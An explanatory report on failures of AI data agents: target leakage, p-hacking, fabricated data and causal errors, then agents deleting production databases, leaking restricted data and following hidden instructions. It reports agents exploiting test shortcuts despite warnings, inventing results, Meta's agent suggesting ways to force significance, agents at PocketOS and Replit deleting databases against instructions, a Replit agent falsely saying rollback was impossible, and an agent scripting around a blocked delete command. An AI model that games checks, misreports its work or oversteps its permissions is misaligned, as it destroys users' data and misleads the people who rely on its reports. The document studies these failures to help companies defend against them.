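An agent that fits a predictive model or runs a statistical test can get every calculation right and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the conclusion is about something outside its data, such as next month's orders or the effect of a discount. Human analysts have long made the same mistakes, but they are easier to make with agents because running another model or test takes almost no effort. Nearly all the evidence comes from research tasks with public or artificial data, and the main exception is an account from Meta.

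### Target leakage

Target leakage is obvious when a model that predicts refunds has the refund date as an input, but other cases are harder to spot. Suppose the small shop wants to predict refunds when each order is placed, and an agent trains the model on last year's orders, including the number of messages each customer sent about the order. The number of messages predicts refunds well in testing, because customers usually write in before they get a refund. But a new order has no messages yet, so in use the model predicts hardly any refunds.

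*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage by the time of the prediction, the population and the intended use, so reading the code is not enough to find it. For example, the message count would be a good input if the shop made its predictions a week after delivery.

Leakage can also come from the way an analyst separates training data from test data. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes overlap leakage, where test rows end up in the training data, and preprocessing leakage, where someone transforms all the data together before splitting it. People often make leakage errors, and *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 affected papers across 30 scientific fields. Agents make them too. The model-building agent in *MLE-STAR* (2025) includes an AI checker because generated scripts sometimes used test data to prepare the training data.

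In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exploit such flaws. They gave seven agents artificial tables with a planted shortcut and told them to get the best score on a public test set. They then scored the agents' models on hidden data without the shortcut. Two AI judges decided whether each final model relied on the shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut | Runs that exploited it |
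|---|---|---|
| Shared entities | The same users or devices appear in the training and test data, so an agent can look up their past values | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Test rows have close copies in the training data | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | There is nothing to learn, but an agent can fit the public answers | 16.3% |

Agents exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Half the prompts explicitly warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. These warnings lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that improvement came from GPT-5.4. Asking agents to justify each experiment's validity made no difference. Six of the seven agents showed, in most of the runs where they exploited the shortcut, that they had recognised it or doubted the method, so ignorance was not the main problem.

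The rate would probably be lower if a company asked for a model that works on new data, because these agents' stated goal was the public score. Looking up an entity's past values can also be legitimate. For example, a shop predicting refunds by its regular customers should use their refund history. Still, agents ignored a clear warning in more than half of the runs that had one.

### Choosing the best of many models

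Suppose an agent trains 50 models to predict refunds, all of them truly 80% accurate, and scores each on the same 1,000 past orders, called the validation set. Chance makes some scores too high and others too low, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors, or 2.8 points, above the true value, so the winning model appears to be about 82.8% accurate. If the shop's existing model is truly 81% accurate, the shop will replace it with one that is 80% accurate.

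The 2.8-point figure is calculated as if the models' errors were independent. Models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same orders, which makes the overstatement smaller. A larger validation set also reduces it, to about 0.6 points with 20,000 orders in the same calculation.

In machine-learning competitions, agents lose some performance when they choose models by validation score. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), the models an agent chose this way reached the 64th percentile on average, while its best models by test score reached the 71st. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing by test score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. These gaps overstate the loss somewhat, because a model chosen by test score also benefits from luck on the test. The scores may also be inflated. *Assembling Insights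 for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that some agents can search the web for material about the competition, including the winning solutions.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary model selection does little harm. Claude agents built models for eight datasets and saw only the models' validation scores. A new agent, without access to the validation data, then rebuilt the models from descriptions of at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments) and largely matched their performance. Descriptions that short can hold little information about quirks of the validation set, so the improvements were mostly real.

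But when the team let the agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 recorded improvements. The validation sets in these experiments were large, with at least 5,000 cases in each classification task, so a small shop with 1,000 orders runs a greater risk of such a gap.

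### Trying analyses until one is significant

A statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, analysts often call a result significant if the p-value is 5% or less. At that threshold, a test of a non-existent effect comes out significant one time in twenty.

Suppose the shop shows half its visitors a green order button and the other half a blue one, and the colour makes no difference. An agent compares the two groups on 20 independent measures, testing each at the 5% significance level. The chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If a false positive favours green and the agent reports only that result, the manager sees what looks like solid evidence for green.

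In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked it for interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. If the data had ten unrelated variables, and the tests of the 45 pairs were independent, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance 58% of the time. The agent mentioned that it had tested every pair, but a manager who received only the finding could not have known to discount it.

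*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". The share of attempts in which an agent reported a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. Some agents corrected for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, so a neutral question might produce fewer false positives.

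On real data, the agents differed in how much the result affected their choice of analysis. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis, while GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose a given analysis when the result looked favourable. On immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose a given analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

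Gunsilius and colleagues use this ratio to correct the p-value. They reset the agent, run it again on many random subsets of the data, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it chooses that analysis twice as often on favourable subsets as overall, then by Bayes' rule a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. However, the method requires many extra runs and does not account for a manager who dislikes the first answer and rewrites the request.

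Managers and an AI agent at Meta both looked for ways to make A/B test results statistically significant, according to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026). The agent helps staff interpret these tests, in which randomly chosen users see different versions of a product. In a number of sessions, it recommended ways to reach significance, such as removing the days with unfavourable readings. One user of the agent asked whether any seven-day period was significant, and another wanted a valid reason to remove a date that was preventing a significant result.

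The paper does not report how often this happened. Meta designed the system so that the language model only chose which procedures to run, and ordinary code calculated every number. This prevents arithmetic errors and invented figures, but not a misleading choice of what to calculate.

Chat assistants also don't reliably refuse to help with research misconduct. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* ("How far does generative AI refuse research misconduct?"), asked them to remove outliers after the fact. Claude consistently refused, but ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. All three complied at least 75% of the time with requests for a less obvious form of misconduct, deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results.

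### Different conclusions from the same data

Even analysts with no preferred answer have to choose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which test to use. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets by four models. An AI auditor accepted 67% of the analyses as valid. For one dataset, accepted analyses disagreed on whether people who watch more television news hold political views that match their ideology more or less closely.

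The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Agents encouraged to search for support for the hypothesis endorsed it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. The auditor rejected over half of the encouraged agents' runs, but the difference persisted among the runs it accepted.

A single choice of measure can account for most of the disagreement between agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Their estimates of how fast trading volume had grown differed widely, and whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. A shop measuring its sales growth faces the same choice between the value and the number of its orders.

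Gao and Xiao then gave the agents written AI reviews of their work, which barely reduced the disagreement. Showing them the five top-rated reports reduced it greatly, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. So when a company asks several agents the same question, their agreement does not confirm the answer if they can see each other's work.

Human analysts also disagree with each other. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared agents' analyses with those of 29 human teams on whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The answer was yes in 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents'.

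Agents can also match human estimates and still draw a different conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent ran 20 times, and its estimates were mostly close to the human ones. When told to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code endorsed it in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

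Agents do best when someone has already chosen the method. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers. For the three best agents, over 85% of the new estimates had the same sign as the originals, and over 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. When Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents with the original code, the agents reproduced essentially every published figure.

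Agents can also track down a fault much faster than people. Meta's agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was counted twice on days when experiment versions changed, which would otherwise have taken a day. But human help still improved results when teams checked whether published social science could be reproduced. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) found that people assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it.

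### Invented data

Suppose the shop's agent needs exchange rates to convert foreign orders, but the service that supplies them is down. The agent could stop, or it could fill in a typical rate from memory and produce a report that looks complete.

Research agents have also fabricated data and results. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on agents for the earth sciences, describes agents that, after a download failed, filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents had to reproduce physics papers, some wrote made-up values to output files in the required format when their simulations failed or ran too slowly. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), experimental results were invented or invalid in about 80% of the cases inspected for an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench. That rate comes from older agents doing machine-learning research, so it is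 weak evidence about a current agent preparing a sales report.

Agents may also use someone else's result instead of producing their own. In pilot runs by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, some agents recalled the published findings of the red-card study instead of analysing the data. In trial runs by Gao and Xiao, agents that were not isolated from one another found and copied other agents' outputs.

Telling an agent not to invent data is not enough. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that when an AI reviewer asked for more experiments, the writing agent often made up the results, which improved the review score. Even when explicitly told not to, it still tended to do this unless it had enough real results to work with.

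Software can enforce the rule more reliably. The earth-science team now requires any tool to return a failure message naming what is missing when it can't reach its source, and a program blocks code that presents random numbers as model output. Meta's reporting tool issues a report only if every table and figure links to a result that the analysis code produced.

### Correlation presented as cause

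Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers and sent a coupon to 200 of them, mostly regulars. An agent has to find out whether the coupon worked. In this example, it had no effect.

| Customers | Bought, with coupon | Bought, without coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Occasional | 4 of 40 (10%) | 76 of 760 (10%) |
| All | 84 of 200 (42%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |

An agent that compares only the totals will report that the coupon raised purchases by 30 percentage points. A model that uses the coupon to predict who will buy would still be fairly accurate, because coupon holders do buy more. The mistake matters only if the shop relies on it to send coupons to everyone.

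Comparing similar customers solves the problem here only because the shop knows who its regulars are. The wrong comparison can also create bias. If the coupon brings people to the website, an agent that studies only website visitors is selecting customers by something the coupon changed. Gao and Xiao's agents found this mistake in one of ten published studies from a leading management journal.

There is little direct evidence on how often data agents make unsupported causal claims about company data. The Thumbtack study lists such claims as a type of failure, and *Beyond fabrication* cites work in which research agents defended explanations that their own data contradicted. Sending a coupon to randomly chosen customers is the reliable way to find out whether it works. Without that experiment, the agent should report that coupon holders bought more and say that the cause is unknown.

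### Which remedy helps with which failure

| Remedy | Helps against | Does not help against |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data that the agent cannot read | Choosing a model on lucky scores, training on test rows | A leaked column that is also in the held-out data, causal claims |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | Repeated testing, verdicts that ignore the results | Invented data, target leakage that the plan overlooks |
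| Log of every analysis | Unreported tests, results that no code produced | Choices made by looking at the data without running a test |
| Trial period beside the existing model | Target leakage, inflated scores | Causal claims |

The warnings in BAITBENCH achieved little, so held-out data has to be kept from the agent by technical means. Even then, if the agent keeps adjusting its model after each score, the held-out set turns into another validation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu slowed this down by telling agents only whether a new model had beaten the best one so far. The agents found models as good as or better than those they found with full scores.

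To expose the fault in its refund model, the shop would have to reconstruct what it knew at the time of each order. Holding back a random fifth of last year's orders would not work, because those records also include the messages customers sent later. Prasad and colleagues could expose the shortcuts in BAITBENCH because they had built hidden data that lacked those shortcuts.

An analysis plan names the data, exclusions, measures, duration and the rule for reaching a verdict. Writing a plan is not enough if nobody enforces it. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code averaged 53 models per run, though its plans implied about 20. The human teams also exceeded their plans, but by a smaller factor. Meta lets staff and agents explore freely when debugging, but expects launch decisions to rest on criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment.

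A preregistered analysis plan offers less protection when a language model also produces the data, for instance by sorting complaints into categories, because an analyst can try several models before writing the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis that will use the next model to be released.

A log shows how many tests an agent ran to reach a result. If the shop's agent ran 20 tests, a simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Meta audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

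In a trial period, the new model makes a prediction for every new order while the shop continues to act on the old model. The shop stores each prediction before it knows the outcome. The refund model would quickly fail such a trial, because new orders have no messages yet. Smaller differences in accuracy take longer to detect, since even after 1,000 orders measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The argument for trial periods rests on logic rather than experiments. Trials also test only whether predictions come true, so to learn whether acting on them improves the business, the shop would have to do so for a randomly chosen group of customers.

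## How do agents come to read, change or delete data outside their task?

An agent overreaches when it goes outside its task, which is a different failure from doing the task wrongly, such as by reporting the wrong revenue. Deletions are the best-documented cases of overreach, because a missing database can take a website down within minutes and the owner often writes about it afterwards. Nearly all the evidence comes from these owners and from the companies whose products they were using, and both have reasons to blame someone or something else.

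### How PocketOS lost its database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account after the recovery, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

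According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, PocketOS's test copy of its system. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login it needed did not work as expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database's files.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a long password that lets a program send commands to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. He says he did not know this and that Railway did not warn him when he created the token.

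Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make it obvious which one to pick. As he describes them, these tokens restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but one for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data.

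The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API, which the agent used, had no such delay. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups also seemed to be gone. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane restored the most recent copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at the rental companies to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest companies were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was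 still billing them.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Crane's first post, which reported three months of missing bookings, is therefore out of date. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but he does not say which copy Railway used. In the end, the damage seems to have been a few days of disruption for PocketOS and its customers.

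### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

The agent's reply is text generated to fit the conversation so far, which here included its rules, its commands and an accusation. A language model has no separate record of its reasons to look up when asked why it did something. The agent could list the broken rules correctly because the rules and its commands were both in the transcript, so the list does not show that it had guessed anything beforehand. A differently worded question might have produced a different explanation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also warns readers to be careful with details that come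 from the chatbot itself.

The confession is still useful as a lead. Crane says the rules quoted in the confession are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own project's rules, so the model had almost certainly received them before it deleted the volume. Railway's records could show whether the two environments shared a volume. The trace is much better evidence than the confession because it contains the commands the agent ran.

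### Three more deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding service Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

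The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, because Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier state, did not work for databases and the agent had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, as he wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation had already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. A simpler explanation for the false claim about the rollback is that the model generated a plausible answer without checking.

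Reports differ on whether the system was live. Fortune (2025) called it a live company database, but according to Digital IT News' *A Vibe-coding Experiment Gone Wrong*, Lemkin said the app was full of data but not yet live. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV (2025) that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. The agent could do this because Replit apps used one database for both development and live customer data, as the company acknowledged in a blog post listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur. TechTarget reports that Masad also said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, which may explain the false claim about the rollback.

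In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, his platform for free courses in data engineering and machine learning. It held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. He described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases and networks. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

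Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no list of existing resources and started to create everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old laptop and told the agent where to find it. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the list of duplicates with the full list of production resources. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish the job. Grigorev did not know the list had changed, and he let the agent go ahead.

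The command deleted the production database, the network around it and the automatic backups. The database's table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev upgraded his support contract with Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a copy of the database that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he had switched off the agent's requests for permission and blames himself for the loss. The agent had also advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the old one's, but he refused because sharing it would save $5 to $10 a month. This is therefore a less clear case of overreach than PocketOS. The agent went beyond the instruction to delete only the duplicates, but its user approved the command.

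In the most recent of the four cases, on 28 July 2026, a Reddit user lost the database of a personal website about ten minutes after trying Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, a newer model. The user had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces part of the user's post, and Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes the steps in more detail.

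The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews, and started rebuilding them from outdated files. Those files did not include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so these two tables no longer existed. The agent reported the damage within minutes, without being asked. The user recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

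| Case | What the agent could reach | How live and test data got mixed up | Instruction it had | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The whole hosting account | A job in staging led to the deletion of a production volume | No destructive commands unless the user asks | All, according to Railway |
| Replit | The app's only database | Development and live use shared one database | Change nothing | The rollback worked |
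| DataTalks.Club | All production infrastructure | The production state file replaced the list of duplicates | Delete only the duplicates | All, after 24 hours |
| Personal website | The live database, without restrictions | The live database's address took the place of a disposable one | None reported | Most |

The outcomes were better than the headlines suggest, in large part because of luck. Grigorev got his data back from a copy he did not know existed. Crane believed for days that his backups were gone, and Lemkin had to ignore what the agent told him.

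*Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar loss. According to the post, Google's Antigravity agent wiped a database while trying to reset an administrator's password. The report is unverified, and the explanation about the password again comes from the agent.

### Borrowed credentials and look-alike databases

A coding agent usually runs on a developer's computer under the developer's user account, so it can open any file the developer can, including the configuration files where programs keep passwords and tokens. The developer needs this access for dozens of jobs, but the agent inherits all of it to do just one.

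So it made no difference why Crane had created his token. Railway's systems checked whether the token was valid and what it permitted, and it permitted both domain changes and deletions. They could not detect that the request came from an agent, or that the agent had found the token by searching through files. Abdelwahab says that Railway treated the request like one from any automated script.

Live and test systems are also easy to confuse, because a test system is useful only if it closely resembles the live one. The small shop's test database would have the same tables as the live database, with the same names. Suppose an agent wants to clear out invented orders before the next test:

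```sql
DELETE FROM orders;
```

The same command that is routine on a test database erases a shop's order history on the live one. The only difference is which database the agent is connected to, and that may depend on a setting someone changed an hour earlier in another window.

Reading these commands more carefully would not reveal the danger. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` would have been harmless before the agent unpacked the old folder. The Prisma command in the July case, `migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison and was destructive only because of the address supplied with it. A person could make any of these mistakes, but an agent works faster and may run several commands before anyone has read the first.

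### Instructions are not permissions

Three of the four agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Instructions are text in the model's prompt that makes some actions less likely, whereas permissions are rules that the database or cloud provider enforces on every request. If the shop's agent has a read-only account, a `DELETE` command fails even if the model ignores all of the manager's instructions.

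Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction rather than a technical lock. After the deletion, he tried to impose another freeze, and he says the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that there was no way to enforce one in apps like Replit. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor user typed an order not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team blamed a serious bug in a mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

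Instructions have some effect, and cases where a prompt kept an agent from touching a database are rarely reported. But the effect may be small, as it was for the warnings in BAITBENCH. Although BAITBENCH tested a different task with different incentives, its result is still a reason not to rely on a prompt to protect a company's only copy of its data.

Rules in a prompt also leave room for interpretation. One rule at PocketOS banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a command in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but a person would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion. Access permissions apply however the agent interprets its instructions.

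The agents also tended to respond to obstacles with more drastic steps. At PocketOS, the obstacle was a login that did not work. At DataTalks.Club, some duplicates would not delete cleanly, so the agent proposed deleting everything on the list at once. Lemkin's agent reportedly ran its destructive commands after some queries came back empty. In each case, the agent went ahead without checking something it needed to know, such as what the volume contained or what was on the list.

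How developers train and test agents may be part of the reason. An agent gets credit for finishing a task, and most data benchmarks give none for stopping to ask. There is no direct evidence that this caused any of the four deletions, but an agent that tries to get around every obstacle will sometimes get around a safeguard. Grigorev retells a story he saw online in which an agent, blocked from using a delete command, wrote a short program that deleted the files instead.

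### Reading more than the user may see

An agent can also overreach by only reading data. Company databases often have row-level rules that decide which rows each person can see. Suppose the shop opens branches in Berlin and Munich, and each manager may see only their own branch's orders. Berlin's orders total 200 and Munich's total 150. When the Berlin manager logs in and adds up the order amounts, the database silently leaves out Munich's rows and returns 200.

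Now the shop adds a data agent that both managers can use. The simplest setup is a single service account, a login for a program rather than a person. The account has to serve both branches, so the shop lets it see all the orders. The Berlin manager asks the agent for "our revenue" and gets 350. The database correctly applied its rules to the agent's account, because the request didn't identify the manager who asked.

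The figure is wrong, and it also exposes data, because the Berlin manager can subtract Berlin's revenue from it to work out Munich's. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own wide permissions on behalf of someone with narrower ones.

Service accounts can also bypass row-level rules. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, these rules do not normally apply to administrators or to the owner of a table. A developer who connects an agent with an administrator's password during a trial may forget to replace it later. The agent can then read more than it should, and no error will alert the developer.

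If the shop told the agent to filter every query by the user's branch, it would again be relying on an instruction instead of a permission. Agents sometimes omit such filters, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Pillai's tests on vehicle-safety data.

Summaries can give away restricted data too. An agent that is allowed to report average salaries by team, but not individual salaries, reveals a person's salary if it reports the average for a team of one. In a team of two, each member can work out the other's salary from the average and their own. Analysts in personnel departments usually leave small groups out of such reports, but an agent will do so only if someone requires it.

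An agent that builds tables can expose restricted data by copying it into a new table. In many systems, the new table does not inherit the protection of the old one. Suppose an agent creates a table of revenue by customer and includes each customer's email address from a protected table. If the agent saves this table in an area open to the whole company, every employee can see the addresses, even though the original table is still protected.

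### Personal data in prompts and logs

Before writing a query, an agent often looks at a few rows to see how a column is formatted:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers LIMIT 20;
```

This is good practice because it prevents many of the silent errors described earlier. But it also copies the names, addresses and phone numbers of 20 customers into the model's prompt, even if the question was only how many customers live in Berlin. If an outside provider hosts the model, the data leaves the company's systems. Whether that is allowed depends on the contract and the law, which the manager who asked the question probably hasn't checked.

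The customer rows an agent reads usually end up in its trace, which the company may keep for months, perhaps in a separate monitoring tool. Engineers who read the trace may not be allowed to open the customer table itself. When a customer asks the company to erase their data, someone deletes the row from the table, but the copies in the traces remain unless the company knows to look there. Turning traces off would prevent this, but the company would lose its best evidence of the agent's mistakes.

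Passwords can leak in the same way. An agent that opens a configuration file to find out which database to use also reads everything else in the file. Any password or token there is then in the prompt and probably in the trace, where it can remain for months after the task ends.

### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. When the shop's manager asks an agent to summarise this week's complaints, the request and the complaints arrive in the same prompt. If one of the complaints contains a sentence addressed to AI systems, the model may treat it as part of its task. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent and only needs to leave text where the agent will read it.

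Databases had a similar problem long before AI. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form, and a badly written program runs it as part of a query. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as code. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. Developers can mark text as data and tell the model not to obey it, but that is another instruction, which the model may not follow.

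How much harm hidden text can do depends on what the agent can access and change. If the agent can only read complaints and write a summary for the manager, the worst likely result is a misleading summary. The risk is much greater if it can also read other customers' records and send messages outside the company, such as emails or replies to complaints, because the hidden text could lead it to include private data in them. If the agent can change tables, the hidden text could lead it to alter the data in them.

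Data agents are unusually exposed to hidden instructions because much of what they read was written by strangers. Product reviews, survey answers, delivery notes and the names people enter in forms all end up in tables. The text can sit there for months before an agent reads it, so an investigator may find nothing unusual in the conversation on the day of the incident. Nobody has suggested that hidden instructions caused any of the four deletions. Those agents were working on ordinary requests from their own users.

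### Runaway queries

An agent can run up a large bill just by querying a table it is allowed to read, because many cloud warehouses charge for the amount of data a query reads or the time it takes.

Suppose a warehouse charges $6 per terabyte read, and the shop's table of website visits is 5 terabytes. A query that reads the whole table costs $30. If an agent runs 40 such queries to explore the table before answering, one question from the manager costs $1,200. An analyst who knew the table would have read only the visit-date column, which might be a fiftieth of the data, for 60 cents.

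Some warehouses read every row of the selected columns, and charge for all of them, even when the agent adds `LIMIT 10` to its query. The agent sees only ten rows and has no sign that the query was expensive.

If an agent joins 100,000 orders with 50,000 customers but omits the join condition, which specifies the column that links them, the database pairs every order with every customer and produces 5 billion rows. The query may run for hours. If the agent stops waiting and retries, the first query may still be running on the server, and the company pays for both. If the agent puts the query into a nightly pipeline, the company pays for it every night until someone notices the charge.

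An agent's query on the database behind a web shop does harm mostly by slowing the site down. The query uses capacity that customers need to place orders, and a heavy enough query can make the site unusable. A small company may still connect its first data agent directly to the live database because it has no other.

### From application databases to warehouses

Most public cases of overreach, including the four deletions, involve application databases, which websites and apps use to store their live data. Most of the agents were coding agents, and their users were small companies or individuals. Most of the causes also apply at a large company with a data warehouse and a team of engineers.

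An analyst's laptop typically has a saved login for the warehouse, and an agent running on that laptop can use it. Companies often keep test and production tables in the same warehouse, distinguished only by a prefix in the name. A dbt project usually has a settings file that lists several destinations, such as development and production. If an agent picks production by mistake, its code overwrites the tables behind the company's dashboards. dbt also has a "full refresh" option, which deletes a table that normally grows a little each night and rebuilds it from the source data. An agent might reasonably try this to fix a failed job, but like any backfill, it can erase figures that the source data no longer covers.

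Deletions are often easier to repair in a warehouse because the original data may still exist in the source systems, and several popular warehouses keep deleted tables for a day or longer. Losing a backup along with its database, as happened at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, is therefore less likely to be the main danger.

Damage that is harder to notice is the bigger worry. Grigorev noticed the deletion because the website went down. If an agent instead changes the amounts in a warehouse table, the dashboards still load, and people may use the wrong figures for weeks. By then, the warehouse may have discarded the old version of the table.

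Reading too much is also more serious in a warehouse, which combines data from many systems. An agent with wide access to a web shop's database can see orders and customers, while the same access to a warehouse might also cover salaries, payments and customer-service conversations. Cases where an agent only reads data it should not have are less likely to become public, because they don't take a website down and the company may never notice them.

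Nobody knows how often agents read, change or delete data outside their task. Cyera, a data-security vendor, has counted 188 cases, but that number depends on what it chose to count. Estimating a particular company's risk from it would also require knowing how many agents were running and what they had access to.

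## Which limits on access and which means of recovery contain the damage?

A company can contain a data agent's mistakes by restricting what the agent's account can do and by keeping a way to undo what the agent did. Most of these controls existed before AI agents. Researchers have measured how fast some of them run, but rarely how much harm they prevent. The argument for using them therefore depends mainly on how they work and on incidents they could have stopped, such as the PocketOS deletion.

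### An account of the agent's own

When an agent runs under a developer's login, it has all the developer's permissions, and the database records its commands under the developer's name. A separate account solves both problems and lets an administrator switch the agent off without locking the developer out.

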